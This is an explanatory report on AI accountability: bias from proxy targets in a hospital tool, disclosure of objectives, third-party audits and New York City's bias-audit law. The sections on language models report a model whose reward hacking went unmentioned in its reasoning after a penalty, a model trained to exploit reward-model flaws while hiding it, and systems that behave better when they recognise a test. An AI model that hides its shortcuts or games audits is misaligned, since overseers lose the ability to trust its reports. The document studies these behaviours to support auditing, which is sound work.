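Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Total cost doesn't look like the best target even for a hospital that mainly wants to save money. According to the study, care programmes work mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. The model that predicted avoidable costs identified more of the spending a programme could prevent than the total-cost model did, and selected more Black patients.

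The 26.7% figure is a better guide than the 46.5% figure to what changing the target alone could achieve, because the simulation that produced the 46.5% used patients' actual health in the year the score was meant to predict. A working model has only earlier records.

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758:

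$$\frac{48{,}772 - 7{,}758}{48{,}772} \approx 0.84$$

The paper's figure of an 84% reduction is therefore correct, and the 86% in Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* is not. The figure comes from a trial on existing records, so it doesn't measure how patients fared under a revised tool.

### What the doctors corrected

The tool did not make the final decision, so doctors could correct it. Unlike the reviewers in the hiring experiments, they dealt with real patients and had information beyond the score. Of the patients who ended up in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%.

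Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias. Even that may overstate their effect, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% has a reported p-value of 0.83 and could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the figures don't isolate the doctors' judgement. But they provide no evidence that doctors could make up for a badly chosen target one patient at a time.

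The same fault can arise wherever records reflect unequal treatment, as the rearrest records behind COMPAS may. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring tools predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may also be biased. The pymetrics models learned from current employees, so they could carry forward any bias that had shaped the workforce.

### What a useful disclosure contains

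The hospital's doctors would have learned very little from a statement that a tool "identifies high-risk patients". The hospital case suggests what they would have needed to know.

| Item | The hospital tool | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find patients who would benefit most from extra care | Who decided that this was the purpose? |
| Target variable | Total medical spending in the following year | Why spending? |
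| The proxy's known gaps | Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than equally ill white patients | Who else uses less care than they need? |
| Weights between goals | None at first, because cost was the only target; the revised target combined health and cost | How much money counts as much as one more illness? |
| Thresholds | Automatic identification above the 97th percentile, a doctor's decision above the 55th | Who falls just short? |
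| Who chose | The manufacturer chose to predict cost | Who can change it? |

The purpose and the target should be stated together because there may be more than one step between them. Health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. They assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the manufacturer then used cost as a measure of need. Replacing cost with illness fixes only the second step. A very sick patient whom nurses can do little to help may still benefit less than a healthier one with badly managed diabetes.

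Developers should quantify the known gaps. The statement "Cost may not fully reflect need" applies to every patient, so it doesn't alert readers to a problem affecting a particular group. A developer that hasn't measured the gap should say so, because a blank entry could also mean that it looked and found nothing.

Thresholds need the same care. A cutoff at the 97th percentile selects about three patients in every hundred however many need help, so it reflects the programme's budget as much as patients' health. The record of who chose the target is most useful if it also lists the options they rejected. In the hospital case, total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions were all defensible targets, and a reader who knows only the chosen target can't tell whether anyone considered the others.

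### Why language models are harder

The manufacturer of the hospital tool could state its target in a few words. A company that builds a screening tool on a language model can't do this so easily, because the tool's behaviour comes from several places:

- **A reward model.** People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.
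- **A written specification.** Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training.
- **A system prompt.** The company that builds the product adds standing instructions ahead of each request, such as "Rank these applicants by how well they fit the role".

The training objective often has this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

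Here $x$ is a request, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is the reward model's score. $D$ measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has moved from the model $\pi_0$ that training started with, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalises that movement. A company could publish this formula in full and reveal almost nothing, because what an outsider would want to know is how the reward model determines $r$.

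Developers usually fit the reward model's score $r$ so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)})$. If raters choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one 73% of the time, the confident answer scores about one point higher, and training favours confidence. That weighting of confidence against accuracy came from thousands of hurried comparisons, not from anyone's decision, and is stored somewhere among the reward model's billions of parameters.

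A written specification describes only what the developer wants, so a useful disclosure also has to describe who provided the ratings behind the reward model, what instructions they worked under, and where the model's scores conflict with the specification.

The system prompt is easier to disclose and, for an employer, often more important. In a prompt, "fit for the role" could mean skills, personality or resemblance to the current team, and the model will apply some mixture of them. The vendor can also rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, so a disclosure needs a version number and a date for readers to tell whether it is still current.

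### A penalty that changed what the model wrote

Developers can also be wrong about what they are rewarding. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a case at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Developers read the reasoning partly to catch reward hacking.

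*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. They come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

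Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run done after Google hid the reasoning. This is decent evidence that the penalty caused the fall, but it comes from only two runs, and "signs of hacking" only indirectly measures how often the model cheated.

Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty partly trained it not to write about them. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the solutions were getting worse. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

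The case also shows a weakness in any disclosure that a company writes from its plans. An honest engineer asked to state this model's objective would have left out the effect on its reasoning, because nobody had intended it. A company can reduce that risk by basing the description on the code and settings that actually ran, and by correcting it when someone finds an error.

### Looking for a hidden objective

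If the developer's description can be wrong, outsiders need a way to find out what a model's training has taught it to pursue. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) tested whether this is possible. The researchers gave a model a hidden objective, then asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 supposed flaws in reward models. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws and to avoid revealing that it was doing so. The model also exploited the remaining flaws, although it had not been rewarded for exploiting them. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward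 models.

Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's internals and training data. Their methods included searching the data and analysing which concepts were active inside the model. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not find the objective.

Four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often such investigations succeed. The training data also contained documents describing the flaws, which gave the successful teams an advantage that real investigators may lack. An objective that arises by accident, like the one in Google's training run, would leave no such description behind. Still, the experiment gives strong reason not to try to infer a language model's objective from its answers, since a single recipe with chocolate in it looks like a matter of taste.

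### Does disclosure invite gaming?

Organisations often object that people will manipulate a system once they know how it works. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that this is a much narrower danger than organisations claim. By "gaming" they mean strategic behaviour that makes people look more eligible than they are. Taking a course that a job really requires isn't gaming, and neither is correcting an error in one's file. They hold that a disclosure seriously increases gaming only if four conditions are all met:

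1. The proxy is loose enough to leave room for manipulation.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they stand to gain.
4. The change improves their score without making them more eligible.

The hospital tool easily meets the first condition. It may meet the second, since a patient could run up higher bills by seeing more doctors. The third probably fails, because few people would spend a year making extra medical visits for a better chance of a nurse's help. A clinic paid for each enrolled patient would have a stronger motive and more control over the records, so gaming by organisations seems a more realistic worry than gaming by patients.

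Cofone and Strandburg add that only the designer chooses the objective, training data and type of model, so the people being judged can't game those choices. Applicants can't change what a vendor decided to predict, but knowing the target can help them guess which facts count. If a vendor announces that its tool predicts how long employees stay, applicants with several short jobs will have a reason to leave some out.

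The reply is weakest for tools that run on a system prompt, because the objective and the criteria may be the same few sentences. An applicant who knows that the prompt asks for "evidence of leadership" can add the word "leadership" throughout a CV in minutes. An employer could reasonably publish that its tool looks for leadership, which any job advertisement might mention, while withholding the exact wording.

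Secrecy doesn't reliably stop people from gaming an algorithm. Cofone and Strandburg cite research on Uber drivers who used online forums to work out together how to game the company's system, until Uber found and closed some of the loopholes. They also cite modelling work in which publishing an algorithm could make its predictions more accurate, even if some people gamed it.

Some claims about gaming are hard to take seriously. New York City's school admissions depend partly on random lottery numbers, which parents can't change, yet officials have defended the secrecy of the process partly by arguing that parents would game it.

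### Does disclosure expose trade secrets?

Vendors also argue that competitors will copy what they disclose, so nobody will invest in better tools. This worry has some basis when a company develops a product at its own expense and sells it to many customers. It has less when a public body commissions a tool, because the contract can already pay for the development. Cofone and Strandburg see no innovation argument for secrecy about systems that governments design for themselves.

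They also explain why secrecy lasts longer for decision tools than for most inventions. A competitor can normally buy a product and take it apart, or come up with the same idea independently, and trade secret law permits both. But a decision tool's results are scattered among thousands of people, and often only the company that uses it can see them together. That company may also hold the only data needed to build a rival tool. Secrecy can therefore protect the vendor for much longer than it needed to recover its investment.

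Their strongest reply is that secrecy may encourage investment in the wrong improvements, because buyers often can't judge a decision tool's quality even after using it. In the hospital case, vendors could compete to predict spending more accurately while Black patients kept losing out to equally ill white patients.

A short statement of the target would not have helped the vendor's competitors, because they were already predicting cost. A vendor has a fair case for not publishing more valuable details in full. Reward models and the data behind them are expensive to produce, and some products are little more than a well-written system prompt on top of someone else's model.

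### Disclosure to auditors only

Much of the conflict goes away if different people receive different information. Cofone and Strandburg suggest giving an auditor or oversight body the parts that people could game, and releasing commercially sensitive details in stages or to a limited audience. For example, a vendor could publish its tool's target and measured gaps but show the full prompt and the data behind the reward model only to auditors, whose levels of access vary.

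European law already takes a similar approach to individual complaints. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), an automated credit assessment had prevented a woman in Austria from getting a phone contract costing €10 a month. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used her data. If the company that made the assessment believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

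Cofone and Strandburg would also use error rates to decide when an organisation has to disclose more. If a tool makes many more mistakes about one group than others, or mostly makes one kind of mistake, the law would presume in favour of further disclosure, and the organisation would have to justify its secrecy. This sensibly avoids demanding full disclosure from every organisation, and publishing error rates reveals little to applicants or competitors.

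But the trigger depends on someone choosing the right outcome to count errors against. Measured by cost, the hospital tool treated Black and white patients almost identically, so it would not have raised the presumption. An auditor given the full code under a confidentiality agreement would also have passed the tool if they checked only whether it did what the manufacturer described.

A system's purpose, its optimisation target and the name of whoever chose them should be public even when other details are confidential. An auditor can measure how well cost predicts illness, but patients and doctors also have a stake in whether a programme for sick people should rank them by cost.

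## Independent audit by outsiders

When a vendor shows its system prompt and training data only to an auditor, everyone else has to rely on the auditor's report. Its reliability depends on what the auditor could examine and whether the vendor could influence the findings.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose the employer whose screening tool recommends women at 0.70 of the men's rate hires an outside firm to audit it. The work has six steps:

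1. The firm and the employer agree which versions of the tool, jobs, groups and months the audit will cover, and list what it will leave out.
2. They set the criteria, such as no job with both an impact ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. The firm writes down its main tests before it sees any results.
3. The employer and the vendor give the firm access to the tool, the records and the staff who can explain them.
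4. The firm runs its tests without telling the vendor beforehand what they are. It also checks that the version it is testing is the one that applicants actually face.
5. The firm shows the employer a draft so that the employer can correct factual mistakes. The final report gives the scope, exclusions, conclusions and reasoning.
6. The employer fixes the problems by an agreed date, and the firm tests again.

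Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a similar process for companies that build the most capable AI systems. They would also let auditors widen an audit's scope when they find something unexpected. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to count the refusal against the company.

An audit can follow the first five steps perfectly and still change nothing. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that accountability requires someone who can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun describes a seven-stage model of auditing that ends in "advocacy", where auditors publicise their results in the hope of change. Publicity may work on a company that depends on public goodwill, but it is a weaker threat to a hiring vendor, whose customers are employers and not the applicants its tool rejects.

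### What each level of access can establish

The same question about a screening tool can be easy or impossible to answer, depending on what the auditor can see.

| What the auditor sees | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on invented applications | Whether changing only the name changes the recommendation | How the tool treats actual applicants |
| Scores behind those decisions | Whether one group tends to fall just below the cutoff | Why the tool gives those scores |
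| Records of live decisions | Selection rates for each group and job | What caused a gap, and whether the records are complete |
| Model, code and training data | What the developers trained the tool to predict, and whether a fairness test works as described | Whether staff always run the test |
| Company documents and interviews | Who approved the tool, and what they knew | Whatever the company has successfully concealed |

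Outside auditors can prove a lot about an AI system without access to its internals. For example, if they give a hiring tool 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the tool recommends the man's CV far more often, then the name caused the difference, whatever the vendor says about the tool's design.

An auditor who sees only outputs can't establish what caused a disparity inside the model, whether the vendor knew about it, or whether the vendor runs another version that behaves differently. The auditor also can't rule out a fault, because they may never have submitted the input that triggers it. In Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, the only team that failed to find the objective was the one that could only send requests and read answers.

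More access, such as access to a tool's scores, can mislead an auditor who uses it carelessly. Suppose every man gets a score of 0.55, while half of the women get 0.9 and the other half get 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, so an auditor who compares averages will find no gap. But with a cutoff of 0.5, the tool recommends all of the men and half of the women. Pitsiorlas and colleagues therefore treat tests on scores as approximate substitutes for tests on decisions.

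The usual labels for auditors' access aren't precise enough. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that some people use "white-box" for access to logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities, but Brundage and colleagues include logits in their lowest level of assurance, alongside black-box access. An audit report should therefore list exactly what the auditors saw.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can edit

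The audited company usually pays for the audit. Paying in full before it sees the findings prevents it from withholding money over a bad result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors may still expect future work to depend on favourable findings. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Some financial rules consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below these limits because there are so few leading developers.

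A company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that make this harder, and they call for urgent research into other ways to pay auditors. For example, a regulator could charge every vendor a fee and assign the auditors itself.

Companies can fairly ask to correct factual errors and remove trade secrets from a report, but they shouldn't be able to rewrite its conclusions or block it. A vendor might call an embarrassing result confidential, so the contract should define "confidential" before the work starts. It also helps if somebody outside the company receives the full text. Brundage and colleagues would give the unredacted report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version.

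The EU's Digital Services Act sets many of these terms by law. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". After either of the last two, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to justify doing something else. The platform must also publish the audit report, but it can remove confidential information first.

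The platforms still choose their own auditors, so the Act limits the problem of repeat business without removing it. The audits also measure compliance with the Act rather than harm. One of the main duties is to assess and reduce certain risks, and an auditor could confirm that a platform had done this diligently without finding out how much damage its recommendations still do.

### Two studies of pymetrics

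Pymetrics, the hiring vendor whose records Bommasani and colleagues analysed, had already paid for an outside audit in 2020. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), reported that the vendor's software enforced the four-fifths rule as promised. (Christo Wilson, who led the audit at Northeastern University, is not the Wilson of the CV-screening experiment.)

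The auditors read the source code and seven completed "notebooks", the files in which Pymetrics' data scientists had built models for clients. Pymetrics picked five at random from the previous six months. The sixth was for a client that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness test, and the seventh came with its data.

The code calculated the impact ratio correctly, and the models didn't use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then manipulated the training data as a dishonest client might, for example by having one employee play the games 50 times and submitting the results as those of 50 people. They never got a biased model past the fairness test.

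The auditors found that the software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the test and uploading a model. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. They considered this a reasonable safeguard.

The terms of the audit were unusually open. Pymetrics paid the university in full, through a grant, before the auditors delivered their findings. Pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before the auditors discussed it in public, but the auditors kept the final say over the text. They posted the contract, budget and work plan on a web page, *Algorithm Audits*, along with an agreement in which Christo Wilson promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors. That agreement protected the company's secrets rather than the audit's independence, which would have called for limits on taking jobs at pymetrics itself.

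The vendor, pymetrics, did have some influence over what the public read. At its request, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' own report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits one section on how pymetrics trains its models. Four of the 2021 paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper states that they didn't materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

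Bommasani and colleagues' data agreement with Pymetrics included no fee. Pymetrics couldn't edit or veto their findings. It could have cancelled the agreement with 30 days' notice, which would have ended their use of the data but not their right to publish. They had to delete the data when the agreement ended, so another team can't rerun the analysis unless the company shares the records again.

| | 2020 audit | 2026 study |
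|---|---|---|
| What the vendor provided | Grant, computing power, code and data | Data |
| What the researchers examined | The process for building models, through seven examples | Recommendations for 1,746 positions |
| Whose results they tested | People in a test set, before release | Actual applicants |
| Who had the final say over the text | The auditors | The researchers |
| Main result | The software enforced the four-fifths rule | Adverse impact against Black applicants at 82 of the 772 positions tested |

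Both results can be true, because the people who apply for a particular job may play the games differently from the people in the test set. Before release, pymetrics ran each model on a test set typically made up of more than 10,000 people from its database, with equal numbers from each demographic group. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the white people and 44% of the Black people in the test set, so it passes with an impact ratio of 0.88. If it then recommends 50% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants for an actual job, the ratio is 0.72. Pymetrics had a yearly check on deployed models that might have caught this drop, but the auditors made clear that their 2020 audit didn't cover that check.

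The difference in scope explains why the studies reached such different results much better than control over the text does, because the vendor had no veto over either study. Funding may still matter indirectly, because a company can refuse to pay for questions whose answers it fears. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the use of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as Black women. Nothing in the published documents shows that pymetrics asked for these limits to avoid bad news. But a reader who checked only whether the auditors were free to publish would have missed the restricted scope, which was the most important limit.

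### Drawing the audited cases from live traffic

A test set can give too favourable a result by accident, and some companies will bias the result deliberately. They can choose easy cases, or their system may behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. deVadoss simulated both problems, again with a 5% limit on failures and a 400-case audit that allows up to 11 failures.

Systems over the limit passed about 46% of the time when the company could, without penalty, misstate the mix of cases its system handles, and 0.2% of the time when it stated the mix honestly.

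For recognition, let $p$ be the system's failure rate in live use, $d$ the share of test cases it recognises, and $\varepsilon$ the proportion by which it reduces its failures on those cases. Its failure rate in the audit is then:

$$p(1 - d\varepsilon)$$

Suppose the system fails in 6% of live cases but cuts its failures by 60% whenever it recognises a test.

| Share of test cases recognised | Failure rate in the audit | Chance of passing |
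|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Half | 4.2% | 8.7% |
| Three-quarters | 3.3% | 33% |
| All | 2.4% | 74% |

deVadoss's remedy is a sealed audit, which uses no special test cases:

1. Before the first case arrives, the auditor secretly picks 400 at random from, say, the next 100,000 live cases.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic "commitment" to that list. It works like a sealed envelope, because nobody else can read the list and the auditor can't change it.
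3. The system handles all 100,000 cases as usual.
4. Independent experts decide which of the 400 outcomes were failures.
5. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check that it matches the commitment.

The system cannot tell whether an incoming case is on the list, so it can do better on the audited cases only by doing better on all of them. The failure rate among the 400 may be too high or too low by chance, but it is not biased in the system's favour. The system in the example would pass 0.2% of the time, however good it was at recognising tests. The sample also has the right mix of cases, because it comes from the cases the system really handles. The commitment prevents the auditor from dropping awkward cases after seeing the results.

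The same 400 cases can show whether an earlier evaluator got the failure rate right. Suppose the evaluator predicted a rate of $r$. For each case, the auditor squares the difference between $r$ and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The average penalty is:

$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

This is lowest when $r$ equals $p$. An evaluator who predicted 2.4% because the system had recognised every test would therefore tend to score worse than one who predicted 6%. With only 400 cases, though, the first evaluator would score better by luck about one time in 20.

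A sealed audit depends on the honesty of the people who judge the outcomes. If the company decides what counts as a failure, it can still produce a pass, and deVadoss acknowledges that statistics can't fix this. The experts must also judge the outcomes without the system being able to detect it while it handles the cases. How much sealing would improve real audits depends on how often deployed systems recognise tests and how much their behaviour changes when they do.

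### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

It is hard to find rare dangers in live traffic, such as a model that could help plan a serious cyberattack. Auditors have to test for them deliberately and need to know what the developer has already found. In what Brundage and colleagues call frontier AI auditing, outsiders use confidential information to check the safety and security of companies whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best.

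They found that nobody was doing this in full as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts and tested a model once, and companies often updated their systems without having them tested again. Some companies didn't name the evaluators they had used. Few assessments looked at how a company makes decisions about safety. Still, government institutes in the UK and the US had tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

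An accurate audit of a model can also give a wrong picture of the company, which may run a less restricted version internally or loosen a filter the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and decision-making. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an audit's conclusion still depends on trusting the company.

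| Level | Length and access | What it can miss | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks; several versions of one system and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews, and tests with safeguards removed | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
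| AAL-3, high | Several years; all models, training data and safety decisions | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, and the 2027 dates assumed that large investments would begin soon.

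Auditors should word their conclusions to match the level of the audit. An AAL-1 auditor might report that a three-week audit found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that the company had followed its own rules before releasing the system. At AAL-3, auditors would also account for the company's computing power to see whether it could have trained a large model without telling them. AAL-4 audits are meant to be reliable even if a company is determined to cheat, and might one day help countries verify an international agreement.

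Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits.

Several of the authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI systems and could gain from rules that require audits. This is a reason to seek cost estimates from other people too, but a weaker reason to doubt the levels themselves, since they require auditors to state what they haven't checked.

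### What laboratories and governments had accepted by late 2026

Some developers have supported outside testing for years. Anthropic called for a testing regime based on insights from industry, government and universities in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing far faster than political institutions could respond.

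Amodei made more specific proposals in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under the legislation he outlined, frontier laboratories would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could also block risky training. Evaluators inside a laboratory could question staff and compare its documents with what it does, which an AAL-1 audit can't do in any depth. They would also spend months alongside the people they were checking, so rules on who pays them and where they can work next would matter even more.

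The plan is not law. In *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

Other companies and some governments have accepted a much looser commitment. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Because outside testing is promised only "where appropriate", a company could plausibly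 claim to have met the commitment with the kind of brief, limited test that Brundage and colleagues found to be common a year earlier.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

The $300,000 estimate is for auditing developers of the most capable AI. Many small companies could not afford that, but an audit that answers a narrower question costs less. If an expert takes 15 minutes to judge each case, 400 cases take 100 hours, and counting selection rates from existing records is quicker. Many buyers can also share the cost of one audit of a vendor's model, although each employer still needs figures for its own jobs.

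Cost is a bigger problem when audits are voluntary, because only careful companies pay for them. Brundage and colleagues think insurers and government buyers could change this by favouring audited systems.

Confidentiality rarely justifies keeping auditors out, because companies can protect their secrets by controlling how auditors work. Pymetrics, for example, let its auditors analyse its code and data only on a virtual computer it had set up. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members can see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where they could use those secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, though so far only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

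The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Many people who understand frontier AI work for its developers or own shares in them, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best qualified. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in a company they audit. Recent employees could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor if they disclosed their interests. This seems a sensible compromise while the field is small, but the lead auditor must know enough to notice when a specialist is too lenient toward a former employer.

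### Audits as publicity

Companies also use audits to advertise. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, Frida Polli of pymetrics mentioned that the company had hired the Northeastern team. The article said the purpose was to ensure that the company's tests "didn't produce a disparate impact on race or gender". The audit couldn't ensure that for live applicants, because it covered only the checks before release. Wilson and colleagues had written that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to limits that they set out at length, but other people can easily omit those limits when they repeat the verdict.

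Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools and concluded that auditing won't produce accountability on its own. But banning companies from mentioning audit results would probably lead to fewer audits, since good publicity is one of the few reasons to volunteer for one. A better rule would require any public claim to include the audit's scope and date. "Passed a 2020 audit of its pre-release checks" is less impressive than "independently audited", but an employer could tell from it that the audit hadn't covered live results.

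Brundage and colleagues also propose that audit findings expire when a system changes materially. To deal with auditors who sell lenient audits, they propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to oversee the auditors of listed companies. It would inspect AI audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

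## What happened when New York City required bias audits

Pymetrics paid for its 2020 audit voluntarily, but audits have been compulsory for many employers in New York City since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that has enough influence over hiring or promotion, and employers must publish a summary of the results. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, so its record is the best available evidence of what compulsory audits achieve.

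### What employers must do

Before using a tool the law covers, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial stake in either. The employer or vendor still picks the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors.

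The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer posts these figures on its website, along with the number of people in each group and the number whose group is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation.

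When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, as many do, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large gap. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The auditor will report an impact ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 applicants, and 75 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

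### What the law leaves out

The law doesn't require a tool to reach any particular result in its audit. In one of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of the 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of the 16 Hispanic men, so the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms this in its list of common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other laws against discrimination still apply.

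Auditors also don't have to test whether a gap could be due to chance. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, but the difference between them has a z-score of about 2.6, so chance is a poor explanation. Readers would have to calculate that themselves from the published figures.

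The audits cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so employers needn't report results by age, disability or pregnancy. The audits also don't measure error rates or check whether a tool's scores predict good work. Auditors don't have to give separate figures for each job, although combining jobs can hide a disparity, as it did in the pymetrics data.

### When a person has the main say

The city's rules limit the law to tools whose output an employer uses in at least one of these ways:

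- The output is the only factor in the decision.
- The output counts for more than any other single factor.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

These conditions can exempt a tool that has more influence on a decision than one the law covers. The law covers a tool whose score counts for 40% of a decision when the CV and interview count for 30% each. If the score and the interview count for 50% each, the tool is exempt unless the employer also uses it to overrule people.

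Consumer Reports' *New Research* pointed out that employers decide for themselves which description fits. A company whose recruiters read each CV alongside the tool's recommendation could plausibly say that the CV counts for more than the recommendation, and so publish no audit, even if another company that used the same tool in the same way did publish one.

The exemption also rests on the assumption that people with the final say will exercise their own judgment. Participants in Wilson, Sim and colleagues' CV-screening experiment had the final say but often followed the AI's bias. An employer could honestly describe that as human decision-making. The rule therefore requires no audit in cases where human review of each decision may offer little protection.

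### Few employers published anything

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look through the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that theirs were exempt. Others may have sent the notices by email, put an audit where the students didn't find it, or never heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which of these employers are breaking the law.

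Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case, which a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring, can cost much more. Nearly all the ratios in the audits they found were above 0.8. That could mean the tools treated people fairly, or that employers with worse figures didn't publish them.

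### 116 audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, tried to collect every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city had no central register, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites, where finding one audit often led to others. Some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so the researchers saved permanent copies.

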